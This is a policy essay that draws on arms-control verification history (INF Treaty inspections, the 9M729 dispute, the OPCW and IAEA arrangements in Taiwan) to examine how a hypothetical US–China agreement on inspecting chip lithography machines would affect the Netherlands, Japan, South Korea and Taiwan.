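The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other much more closely than before. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Western Europe and the American missiles that NATO had deployed to counter them. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

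American and Soviet inspectors first checked each other's declared stocks and then watched the destruction. They could also make short-notice visits to listed sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the yearly limit as 20 visits for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for another five, which adds up to 185 for each side. In addition, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

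The inspectors' reports were joint documents. The cover of Harahan's history *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* shows an American navy captain and a Soviet colonel signing one in May 1991, after the last SS-20 was destroyed. Two rivals can sign such a report without much difficulty because it records how many missiles they have just watched a crew destroy and doesn't require either side to judge whether the other is complying with the whole treaty.

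Many of the American missiles were in Western Europe, so Soviet inspectors needed to enter bases there. Three days after signing the treaty, the United States made an agreement with the five host countries: Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. The five promised to help the United States carry out its obligations, including inspections (text published by the U.S. Department of Defense). Britain also exchanged notes directly with the Soviet Union on 21 December 1987, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1988). The Soviet Union had missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and needed their consent too.

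The host countries had some bargaining power, because the inspections could not go ahead without them. But the agreement covered visits to their own territory and gave them no right to inspect Soviet bases. Even on their soil, escorting the Soviet teams was a duty of the American inspection agency under the U.S. Code. The Netherlands had to open a base at Woensdrecht to inspection even though it had never received its missiles, while Dutch officials depended on Washington to tell them what American inspectors saw in Russia.

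If Washington and Beijing wanted to include the EUV machines in Taiwan and South Korea, they would need the same kind of consent. Seoul could then ask for more than the Europeans got, such as copies of the inspection reports from China.

European allies had good access to American negotiators. In 1979 NATO had agreed to deploy new American missiles in Europe while seeking limits on Soviet ones, and it set up a special group in which Washington consulted its allies about the talks. The allies could see that the resulting INF Treaty addressed their main fear, and inspectors and sometimes journalists watched the missiles being destroyed. No allied government seriously disputed that the declared missiles were gone.

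Undeclared missiles in East Germany came to light through a political change there, not through an inspection. In March 1990 the country's government revealed that its army had 24 SS-23s, a Soviet missile banned by the INF Treaty. American inspectors had visited Soviet bases in East Germany, but nobody had declared the East German army's missiles. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some SS-23s as well. Moscow said it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, and Washington accused it of negotiating in bad faith.

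### Japan and the missiles in Asia

Early Soviet proposals for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered only Europe, which worried Japan. The SS-20 missile travelled on a truck and could reach targets about 4,000 kilometres away, so the Soviet Union could move missiles from Europe to Siberia, within range of Tokyo. At the Williamsburg summit in 1983, Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone helped secure a statement from the seven leading industrial democracies that their security was "indivisible" and needed a global approach.

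At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to remove all these missiles from Europe but keep 33 in Asia, with 99 warheads. By the next summer he had accepted a worldwide ban. Japan's objections were one reason among several. Washington had proposed a worldwide ban in 1981, and European governments also feared that missiles in Asia could be moved back to Europe.

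The worldwide ban also made violations easier for Japan to recognize. With a limit of 33 missiles, a Japanese analyst who spotted one near Lake Baikal would have needed the full Soviet list to know whether it was legal. Under the ban, any such missile was a breach once the deadline for destruction had passed. The US–China agreement in this example sets a limit on machines, so a Japanese company that found an unfamiliar immersion machine in Wuhan could not tell from the machine alone whether China had broken the agreement.

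American inspectors visited SS-20 bases in Siberia under the INF Treaty, but no Japanese inspectors took part. Japan had to trust the American results, though its view of what the treaty should cover had already prevailed.

### How Washington told its allies about the 9M729

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001. In a November 2018 press briefing, Daniel Coats, then US director of national intelligence, said Russia had probably begun secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. He also described how Russia did this. The briefing was published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*.

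The INF Treaty allowed each side to test a cruise missile at ranges over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if it planned to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia used such a launcher to fly the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, but over less than 500 kilometres. Either test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

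| Date | What Washington did | What allies and the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Noticed activity that raised concern | Nothing in public |
| Late 2011 | Began telling members of Congress | Nothing in public |
| 2013 | Raised the matter with Russia | First press reports, in November |
| January 2014 | Told NATO allies about the tests | The *New York Times* reported the briefing |
| July 2014 | Declared a violation | A public finding that did not name the missile |
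| Late 2017 | Named the 9M729 | NATO expressed "serious concerns" |
| July 2018 | Kept pressing Russia to comply | NATO leaders called a violation "the most plausible assessment" |
| October 2018 | Announced that it would leave the treaty | Allies urged Russia to save it |
| November 2018 | Described the tests | The Dutch government confirmed the breach |
| December 2018 | Declared a material breach | NATO foreign ministers agreed that Russia was violating the treaty |

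Part of the delay was reasonable, because American analysts had to connect tests that Russia had designed to look unrelated, and an accusation in 2008 might have been wrong. But some members of Congress knew in late 2011, and NATO as a whole seems not to have heard until January 2014. Some Republicans later complained that the Senate had approved another arms treaty with Russia in 2010 without knowing about the problem.

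Washington also had to protect its sources. Coats said Russian officials kept asking for more information to work out how the United States had detected the missile. But soon after the public finding of 2014, *Russia's INF Treaty Violation* pointed out that the lack of detail let Russian officials deny the charge and make accusations of their own. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its name.

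As in the 1970s, the two sides had a private commission for such disputes, this time the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything. By then, according to press reports, Russia had deployed the missile.

More inspections might not have done much to settle whether Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty. While the treaty's inspections lasted, American inspectors could visit only the sites it listed, and a missile's range is hard to judge by looking at it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but NATO countries stayed away. Andrea Thompson, the American official responsible for arms control, said that inspecting the missile would not show how far it could fly. Lithography inspectors would have an easier job, because an expert can tell an EUV machine from a DUV machine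 without seeing it run.

### What the Dutch could confirm

On 27 November 2018 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote to their parliament that the Netherlands could confirm "eigenstandig" (independently) that Russia had developed the 9M729, a missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres, and was introducing it (*Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2018). They said the Netherlands would base its future positions on this finding.

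The letter described no evidence, and The Moscow Times (2018) noted that the ministers cited unspecified intelligence. The ministers may have had Dutch sources, or Dutch analysts may have reached their own judgement partly from American data. The ministers also wrote that the United States, the Netherlands and other allies had been pressing Russia since 2013, slightly before the NATO briefing. A few allies may have known before the rest, or 2013 may be a rough date for the whole campaign.

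The letter's timing is somewhat suspicious. President Trump had announced five weeks earlier that the United States would leave the treaty, and on the day of the letter Coats said he was going to Brussels to brief NATO defence and intelligence officials, as BSS/AFP (2018) reported. Trump's decision gave allies a strong reason to show unity. But the Dutch ministers did not simply repeat the American position, because they said they would keep working to save the treaty.

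A second opinion is most useful when it is based on different evidence. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of Washington's accusations are true. Suppose Dutch intelligence confirms 60 per cent of real breaches and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false accusations. Out of 100 accusations, the Dutch would confirm 48 true ones and two false ones, so an accusation they confirmed would be true 96 per cent of the time. An accusation they could not confirm would be true 64 per cent of the time. These figures would not hold if Dutch analysts worked from the same American satellite images, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

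The Dutch finding also came late. By Coats's account, Russia had finished testing the missile by 2015 and had several battalions of them by the end of 2018. Allied intelligence helped NATO agree on who was to blame for the treaty's collapse, but it did not arrive in time to stop the deployment. Japan was in an even weaker position because it was not part of the NATO meetings where allies compared their findings, although Coats said the missile threatened parts of Asia as well as most of Europe.

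### The chemical weapons exemption that nobody used

The two powers first tried to combine their own inspections with those of an international body when dealing with chemical weapons. On 1 June 1990, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing them, cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002, and inspect each other's destruction plants. Other countries were still negotiating a worldwide ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention.

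The convention's authors expected the bilateral inspections to go ahead and did not want international inspectors to repeat them all. Article IV(13) therefore tells the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, to limit its own work to "complementary" measures if it considers that:

- the rules for checking in the other agreement are consistent with the convention's;
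- carrying out that agreement gives enough assurance that its parties are complying with the convention;
- the parties keep the OPCW fully informed of their inspections.

The next paragraph gives the OPCW the right to monitor how the parties carry out the other agreement, and the parties must still declare their weapons to the OPCW. The council has 41 member states, so Washington and Moscow could not have granted themselves the exemption.

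These rules start with full international inspection, and two rivals have to earn any reduction. Euratom's members, by contrast, already had their own inspectors at work, and the IAEA was arguing for more access.

The US–Soviet agreement to inspect each other's destruction of chemical weapons never came into force, because Russia lost interest in it. When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore had no bilateral inspections to rely on. It had to check the destruction itself, with its own inspectors present while the plants operated. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Other countries still had the assurance of OPCW inspections, though the OPCW had more work to do than its planners had hoped.

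So nobody knows how well the exemption would have worked. The council might have found it hard to tell two of its most powerful members that their inspections were not good enough. Still, the three conditions would be easy to apply to lithography. An outside body could start with the right to count every covered machine, then count fewer as long as the Americans and Chinese sent it their full inspection reports.

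### The Trilateral Initiative

Nuclear warheads posed a harder problem, because their owners could not show them to outsiders. In September 1996 the American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative, as the Acronym Institute records. They wanted the IAEA to verify plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes, including pieces still in classified shapes. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of it, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the agency's normal safeguards did not suit such material.

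The three parties' engineers designed a measuring system that would give only a yes-or-no result. An inspector would place a sealed container in front of radiation detectors, and a computer would check whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of the kind used in weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspector would see only a green or red light, not the readings. The owner had to be sure that the equipment leaked no secrets, and the IAEA had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to give a false result.

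Over six years the parties held 98 joint meetings and other events and made substantial progress on these problems, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). The work ended in 2002 with a model agreement that Shea and Rockwood think could still be useful, but neither country signed an agreement based on it or put any plutonium under the new system. Both governments had changed since 1996, and neither pushed to make the engineers' work binding.

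Even if the Trilateral Initiative's inspection system had gone into use, it would have reassured other countries about only a small part of the US and Russian arsenals, because the two countries would have chosen which material to submit and the IAEA would have learned nothing about the rest. The system was meant to show inspectors a green light if an item passed, without revealing secret details. For lithography machines, screens like those that hid Brazil's centrifuges from inspectors at Resende could serve much of the same purpose. The Initiative's six years of successful technical work gave other countries no reassurance, because neither the United States nor Russia had committed to using the result. By contrast, both had accepted international inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention before their bilateral plan for chemical weapons fell through.

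### Who inspects in 99 treaty provisions

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden, have built a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. One part lists 99 provisions for verifying compliance, from treaties made between 1959 and 2015. Several small teams analysed these provisions during a two-day research event in April 2026.

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors sort the provisions into three groups: the parties inspect each other, the treaty creates a new organisation to inspect, or the parties use an existing one. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, give the results for treaties between two parties and for larger ones:

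| | Two parties (61 provisions) | More than two (38 provisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An organisation inspects | 5% | 47% |

Rivals that make a treaty with each other nearly always do the inspecting themselves, so a US–China agreement with an outside inspectorate would be unusual. Outside organisations do the inspecting under only 21 of the 99 provisions, but under nine of the 13 that Chennery and colleagues class as challenge inspections, in which an inspector follows up a suspected breach.

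Governments may not use these rights, however. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. China and the United States are powerful enough to need no protector, so a small country might be even more reluctant to accuse either of them.

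The counts have other weaknesses. One treaty can contain many provisions, so a few long US–Soviet treaties could dominate the figures for two-party agreements. The teams also disagree on the number of treaties for the same 99 provisions, with Andersson Sundén and colleagues giving 33 and Chennery and colleagues 31. Neither team counts how often other countries saw the results, which is what an official in Tokyo would most want to know.

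*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), by a third team from the same event, gives 31 agreements a score out of 100 for how intensively they were verified. Three US–Soviet or US–Russian treaties scored highest, with the INF Treaty third at 54. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, came fourth at 49. The team attributes this ranking to the ability of two equal rivals to demand thorough inspection from each other.

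But the ranking depends on what the score is meant to measure. Wan and colleagues gave extra weight to the number of provisions, the depth of access, automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's whole life. They gave less weight to the inspectors' independence, which they regard as part of the institutional setting. That makes sense for a government with its own inspectors in the other country, but the Dutch or Japanese government would have good reason to give independence much more weight. The Iran deal might then rank above the INF Treaty.

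## What the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would each need to know

None of these four governments has said how it would respond to mutual inspection, because neither the US nor China has proposed it. But all four have reacted to American pressure over chips or to Donald Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping, and those reactions suggest what each would ask. Taiwan's position is the hardest, because its officials would first have to find out whether the agreement treated their fabs as American, Chinese or neither.

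### The Netherlands and the machine that may not exist

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had asked ASML whether one of its EUV machines could have reached China. ASML said it had never shipped one there. The Commerce Department did not say whether it had evidence, and it was unclear what information would settle the matter, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*.

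The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML told American officials it knew the exact location of all 340 EUV machines it had built, including 26 decommissioned ones. The company asked several times for evidence and received none. People briefed on the American claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it very unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, though some believed that parts might have, through ASML's suppliers or other companies. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating.

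Even if the United States promptly told the Dutch government about a Chinese breach, the Dutch would need enough detail to know whether the breach was real. If American inspectors in a Chinese fab passed on a machine's serial number, ASML could quickly check whether the machine was one of its own, but if they reported only "concerns", the Dutch would be no better off than they were in July.

A lot of Dutch money would depend on the answer. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. After that, Washington could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The usual estimate of the service revenue at stake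 is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or more than €4.5 billion based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

The Dutch foreign ministry has called the US MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If American inspectors reported a breach, the bill's supporters would cite it, while a clean report would help the Dutch argue for continued servicing. The Dutch government would therefore be relying on the findings of a government that was also trying to change Dutch policy.

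ASML could also get into legal trouble in China. IO+ reports that under decrees Beijing issued in 2026, foreign companies risk severe punishment if they drop a contract because of another country's sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing a Chinese fab because of an American finding, it might have to defend itself there without being able to show the evidence behind it.

The Dutch would also want to know how the agreement treats upgrades. It limits the number of machines but not their speed, and ASML's engineers can make an installed machine faster. If they made 300 immersion machines 10 per cent faster, Chinese fabs would gain as much capacity as 30 new machines, but the inspectors' count would not change. Washington might accuse the Dutch of breaching the agreement's purpose, and the Dutch would have no seat on the joint commission to dispute it.

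If China did cheat, the Netherlands could respond more forcefully than most countries, by banning ASML from servicing its machines there. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese fabs' yields, the share of chips that work, would fall within 12 to 18 months. That is slow, and critics of a ban warn that Chinese companies might use the time to take the machines apart and copy them. Dutch governments have also been careful to make export-control decisions themselves. In 2024 The Hague took over the licensing of two older immersion models from Washington, after members of parliament asked what American control of those exports meant for Dutch sovereignty (tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*).

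The inspections could harm ASML. Chinese inspectors in Arizona would stand next to its EUV machines, which China is trying to reproduce. The Dutch have lost sensitive technology before, in the 1970s, when A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, stole blueprints from a Dutch laboratory and used them to start his country's nuclear weapons programme. The Dutch government has not commented on the risk from lithography inspectors, but it would probably want to see the rules before any visit. It would need to know how close the inspectors could get, whether they could take photographs, and whether ASML's staff could cover parts of the machines first.

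### Japan and the fear of a bargain over its head

Japan's relations with China were already bad when Trump began his series of summits with Xi. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a crisis over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could justify using force. China has since sanctioned 40 Japanese companies and curbed tourist travel to Japan. Browne (2026), in *What Asia fears more than a US-China showdown*, writes that Takaichi looked to the White House for support and met with silence. He cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Trump phoned her and asked her to tone down her language.

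Xi himself raised Japanese rearmament when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and his vehemence surprised the American officials in the room, according to a *Financial Times* account retold in Mediafax's *Xi Jinping a criticat dur „remilitarizarea” Japoniei*. Trump replied that Tokyo had to take a firmer stance on security because of North Korea. It was unclear whether he also mentioned China, which Japan considers the bigger threat.

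William Chou of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reports in War on the Rocks' *Asian Reactions to Trump's Summit with Xi* that officials in Tokyo still felt "cautious relief" after that summit. One reason was that the United States and China had not set up any concrete framework for cooperation. A mutual inspection agreement would be such a framework. One Japanese economic official told Chou that even the new trade and investment boards might let China normalise the idea of a "G2", in which the two powers would settle the world's main questions between themselves. Browne notes that Trump has revived the term.

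After Xi visited Washington in September, Trump telephoned Takaichi. She said he had given her a "fairly detailed" account of the talks, and presented the call as proof of a strong alliance. Ríos (2026), in *Japón ante el nuevo entendimiento entre Trump y Xi*, found it revealing that Tokyo needed to learn from Trump himself what had happened. Roy (2026), in *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips*, writes that Japan and South Korea had approached the talks with apprehension, but also with some hope of more American support.

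If Japan learned about inspections through telephone calls from the US president, it would hear only what the president chose to mention. Japanese officials could not check these calls against the inspectors' records, and the next call might come after a trade dispute between the two countries. They would be better off with a written right to receive each inspection report at the same time as Washington. Japan had no such right to reports on Soviet missile inspections in the 1980s and depended on American results, but relations between Washington and Tokyo were warmer then.

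Japan would know a few things without being told, because a hidden Chinese fab would need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that every lithography machine needs, and equipment to apply and develop it. Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the coating and developing equipment for EUV.

Japan could also withhold chip materials from China. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean companies began looking for other suppliers. Chinese companies would do the same, and their government already wants domestic substitutes, so Japan could probably use this power effectively only once.

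The agreement would leave out one Japanese product that might become important. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which stamps a pattern into the coating on a wafer instead of projecting it with light. The company delivered one to a research institute in Texas in 2024 and claims that it can print features fine enough for advanced chips. No large fab has yet shown that the machine can replace EUV. If one did, American and Chinese inspectors counting EUV and immersion machines would not count it, and the two powers might then ask Japan to accept a limit on a machine it had invented.

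### South Korea's fabs in China

Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory used for storage, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi. The agreement covers machines on each party's territory no matter who owns them, so all three plants would count as Chinese sites, and American inspectors would visit them.

China's limit would therefore include machines that belong to South Korean companies. If China may hold 300 immersion machines and foreign-owned fabs have 50, for example, Chinese companies can have 250. If the foreign companies left and took their machines, Chinese companies could have 50 more, so Beijing would have a new reason to obstruct Samsung and SK Hynix. Exempting foreign-owned fabs would remove that incentive, but a Chinese company might then evade the limit by placing machines in a joint venture with a foreign partner.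 Seoul would probably prefer a separate limit for foreign-owned fabs, with the owner of every machine recorded on the list.

Samsung and SK Hynix already depend on decisions in Washington. Until the end of 2025 they had standing permission to bring American chip-making tools into their Chinese plants. The US government then replaced it with annual licences (Techzine, *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*). The companies have responded by increasing their spending on equipment for those plants through 2027, while they can still get it (Wang (2026), *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*).

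In November 2026 Washington was holding back approval of American equipment for the Dalian plant, even though SK Hynix was planning a large investment in the United States. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) puts it at about $45 billion for two fabs in Marcy, New York. Wang's *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026) reports that the company also faced a year-end deadline for a tax incentive. Lee's *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026) uses the dispute to argue that Washington needs the Korean companies too much to treat them this way.

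Under mutual inspection, the US government would both decide on these licences and send the inspectors. An American inspector who found an unlisted machine in Wuxi would give Washington a reason to refuse the next licence. Even if no unlisted machine turned up, a plant manager hoping for a renewal might feel obliged to show inspectors more than the agreement required. The inspectors might then see production methods that would interest Micron, an American competitor of Samsung and SK Hynix in memory chips. Seoul would therefore want to have a Korean official present at these visits and to receive a copy of the report before the joint commission met.

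Korean staff at the Samsung and SK Hynix plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian could tell Seoul whether inspectors had described those plants correctly, a check most third countries could not make. But they could not check the fabs that matter most to South Korea, which belong to the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. IO+ reports that these two companies have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. An honestly enforced limit on immersion machines would protect Samsung and SK Hynix from Chinese competition, so Seoul would want a strict count. It would also have to consider whether Washington might overlook a few extra machines at CXMT in return for something unrelated to memory chips.

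South Korea has some bargaining power. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors need, and both have EUV machines in the country that an agreement could cover only with Seoul's consent. But that power is limited, because its companies would be waiting for the next American licence while it negotiated. South Korea's main military worry is North Korea, and it would learn nothing about that threat from the inspections. Browne reports that the United States moved missile-defence batteries out of South Korea during the 2026 war with Iran, and Korean officials may regard that as a better guide to American intentions than any count of machines in Shanghai.

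### Where Taiwan's machines would count

An agreement that covers machines "on the territory of the two parties" would run into trouble over Taiwan in its first sentence. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it could say that TSMC's EUV machines, the largest group in the world, belonged on its own list. Washington would refuse to count them there, but Beijing would not sign a document that called Taiwan anything else. The negotiators might avoid the word "territory" altogether and list the covered fabs by name. They would still have to decide what to do about the ones in Taiwan:

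| Treatment of Taiwan's fabs | Attraction for Taipei | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Count them on the American side | Washington would have to defend the count | An American limit would bind Taiwanese companies |
| Leave them out | No limit and no inspectors | China would see a large gap in the American limit |
| Admit mainland inspectors | Very little | Taipei would seem to accept Beijing's authority |
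| Admit an outside body | It could follow the IAEA's practice in Taiwan | No such body exists for lithography |

Counting Taiwan's fabs as part of the American total could do Taiwan great harm, even though it might look like protection. Suppose each side may hold 100 EUV machines. TSMC probably has more than that in Taiwan, so the United States could meet the limit only if TSMC gave some up or stopped using them. American officials would then decide how much of Taiwan's main industry to close, and they might prefer to spare Intel's plants in Arizona and Oregon.

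Taiwan has publicly resisted a milder form of this. In September 2025 Lutnick suggested that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. Within days Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice-premier, said her government had not discussed a fifty-fifty split and would not agree to one.

Leaving Taiwan out would be easier diplomatically, but China would have little reason to accept it. American companies such as Nvidia design AI processors at home and have TSMC make them in Taiwan. If the agreement limited only the machines in the United States, American companies could keep buying as many chips as TSMC could make, while China's production stayed under its limit. Beijing would probably ask for a limit on American purchases from Taiwan instead. Chinese inspectors would then want to see TSMC's sales records, which would raise the question of access again.

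TSMC also has a fab in Nanjing, which would count as a Chinese site under any version of the agreement. It needs an annual American export licence, as the Korean plants do, according to a company statement quoted on SoylentNews. So Taipei, like Seoul, would need to know who visited the plant and who read the report.

### How the IAEA inspects in Taiwan

Outside inspectors have worked in Taiwan for more than half a century, although most of the world does not recognise it as a state. The government in Taipei lost China's seat at the United Nations in October 1971. On 6 December that year it signed an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Three days later the IAEA's Board recognised Beijing as China's representative.

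The agreement appears in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/158. It builds on a right that the United States already had. When Washington supplied nuclear equipment and material under a 1955 agreement, Taipei had accepted American inspections to confirm that it used them only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA took over the job under a three-way agreement in 1964. INFCIRC/158 replaced that agreement and set out how the work would continue:

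1. The United States and Taiwan jointly tell the IAEA about each transfer, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
2. The IAEA adds the item to an inventory and sends both governments a copy at least once a year.
3. While an item is on the inventory, the IAEA inspects it and the United States suspends its own right to do so.
4. If the IAEA can no longer verify that an item has no military use, it takes the item off the inventory.
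5. The IAEA may then give the other government what it knows, so that the government can use its own rights again.

The last two steps would be useful in a lithography agreement because outside inspectors blocked by a government could pass their evidence to a country with the legal right and the power to act on it. Most safeguards agreements have no such arrangement.

Beijing tried to stop the inspections. In September 1972 the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, said he would feel obliged to inspect unless the agency's governing bodies cancelled the agreements, according to *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu* (Popescu, 1972). In October his inspectors visited a research reactor that Canada was supplying.

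Inspectors found "nothing worrying" at Taiwan's reactor, but an IAEA official warned that within a few years it might produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium annually, enough for one or two bombs. The agency's legal department argued that its agreements with Taiwan were still valid, so the agency had to apply them. When Canada sought China's tacit approval, Beijing replied that it would accept no further contact between the IAEA and Taiwan (Aninoiu (1972), in the secret *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*). The inspections continued despite this objection. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and has tolerated them since, presumably because it does not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons either.

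The arrangement also survived Washington's recognition of Beijing in 1979. The American Congress passed a law, the Taiwan Relations Act, that kept the nuclear agreement in force, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. A new agreement replaced the old one in 2014. The president's message in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 113-86* (2014) identifies the new agreement's parties as the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, two nominally unofficial bodies that do the work of embassies.

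Taiwan agreed in 1998 to the measures in the Additional Protocol by exchanging letters with the IAEA instead of signing a treaty. Its regulator also keeps a nuclear expert at Taiwan's office in Austria to deal with the agency, according to the NSC's *IAEA*. The IAEA handles Taiwan's status with footnotes. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds in a footnote, "And Taiwan, China". A second footnote says the wording implies no opinion on the legal status of any territory.

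Taiwan worked on nuclear weapons while the IAEA was inspecting its nuclear programme. In 1978 the American embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping the option of building them open, according to records published by the National Security Archive, an American research group. Ten years later the CIA smuggled out a senior figure in the programme, and Taiwan moved its research away from weapons under American pressure. The IAEA's inspections made it harder to divert material, but the United States ended the programme by using a human source and its influence over an ally. Taiwan's record since then is much better. An opinion article in Defense One (2020) calls Taiwan "a top performer" and says that it applies the IAEA's highest standard of safeguards to its civilian nuclear programme.

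Lithography inspectors could copy the footnotes and the exchange of letters, but an agreement like INFCIRC/158 would be much harder to obtain today. The IAEA Board approved it in February 1971, while Taipei still held China's seat. The OPCW, which began work in 1997, has no similar arrangement with Taiwan, and its inspectors do not visit the island's large chemical industry.

INFCIRC/158 also relied on a supplier's rights. The United States had provided the nuclear equipment, so it had inspection rights that it could pass to the IAEA. Taiwan's EUV machines come from the Netherlands, so the Dutch government could in principle make inspection a condition of future export licences and then pass the right to an outside body. Taipei might accept that more easily than a demand from Beijing, because it would be agreeing to a supplier's terms. Inspecting the machines TSMC already has would still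 require the company's consent.

### Inspectors from the mainland

Taiwan's government would find it very hard to admit inspectors sent by Beijing. The inspectors would arrive under a treaty that Taiwan had not signed, and Beijing would regard their trip as domestic travel. If Taipei admitted them without comment, Beijing could cite the visit as evidence that its authority extended to the island.

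Inspectors also need legal protection. Under INFCIRC/158, Taiwan gives the IAEA's staff and equipment privileges and immunities, so the authorities cannot arrest an inspector or seize a camera during a dispute. Taiwan's security services would be unlikely to want to give the same protection to Chinese officials with measuring instruments inside plants that China might try to seize or disable in a war.

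Refusing inspections would also cause problems for Taiwan. If its fabs were counted as part of the American side, Beijing could treat a refusal to admit Chinese inspectors in Hsinchu as an American breach and bar American inspectors from Shanghai. Washington would then press Taipei to let the Chinese inspectors in.

China and Taiwan have been able to cooperate on technical matters when relations were better. In 2011 their semi-official organisations signed an agreement on nuclear power safety that provided for visits and exchanges of information. But Beijing suspended regular contact in 2016, after Taiwan elected a president from a party that rejects Beijing's claim to the island. That party still holds the presidency.

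The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* lists six assurances that Taiwan proposed and Washington accepted in 1982. One was that the United States would not become involved in determining Taiwan's sovereignty. If American negotiators agreed with China on whose inspectors could enter Taiwanese fabs, many people in Taipei would think they had settled more than a technical matter, even if the negotiators said otherwise.

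American inspectors would be more welcome in Taiwan than Chinese ones, but Beijing would have little reason to trust an American count of the machines at America's main chip supplier. China would also object to American officials doing government work there. A body with no American or Chinese staff would have the best chance of acceptance, especially if it could handle Taiwan's status through letters and footnotes, as the IAEA does.

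### Would an accurate count make Taiwan safer?

Taiwan's greatest fear is a Chinese attack or blockade, and it would learn very little about either from a truthful report on lithography machines. Missiles need few chips by industry standards. If China wanted to build 10,000 more missiles with 100 chips in each, it would need 2,000 wafers at 500 chips per wafer. A fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month could finish them in a day and a half. Most of those chips could also be made without an immersion machine.

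A limit on AI chips might slow some Chinese military work, such as software that picks out targets in satellite images. Taiwan would benefit, though nobody outside the Chinese armed forces could say how much. But China could give its military priority for the chips it was still allowed to make, leaving the shortage to its civilian companies.

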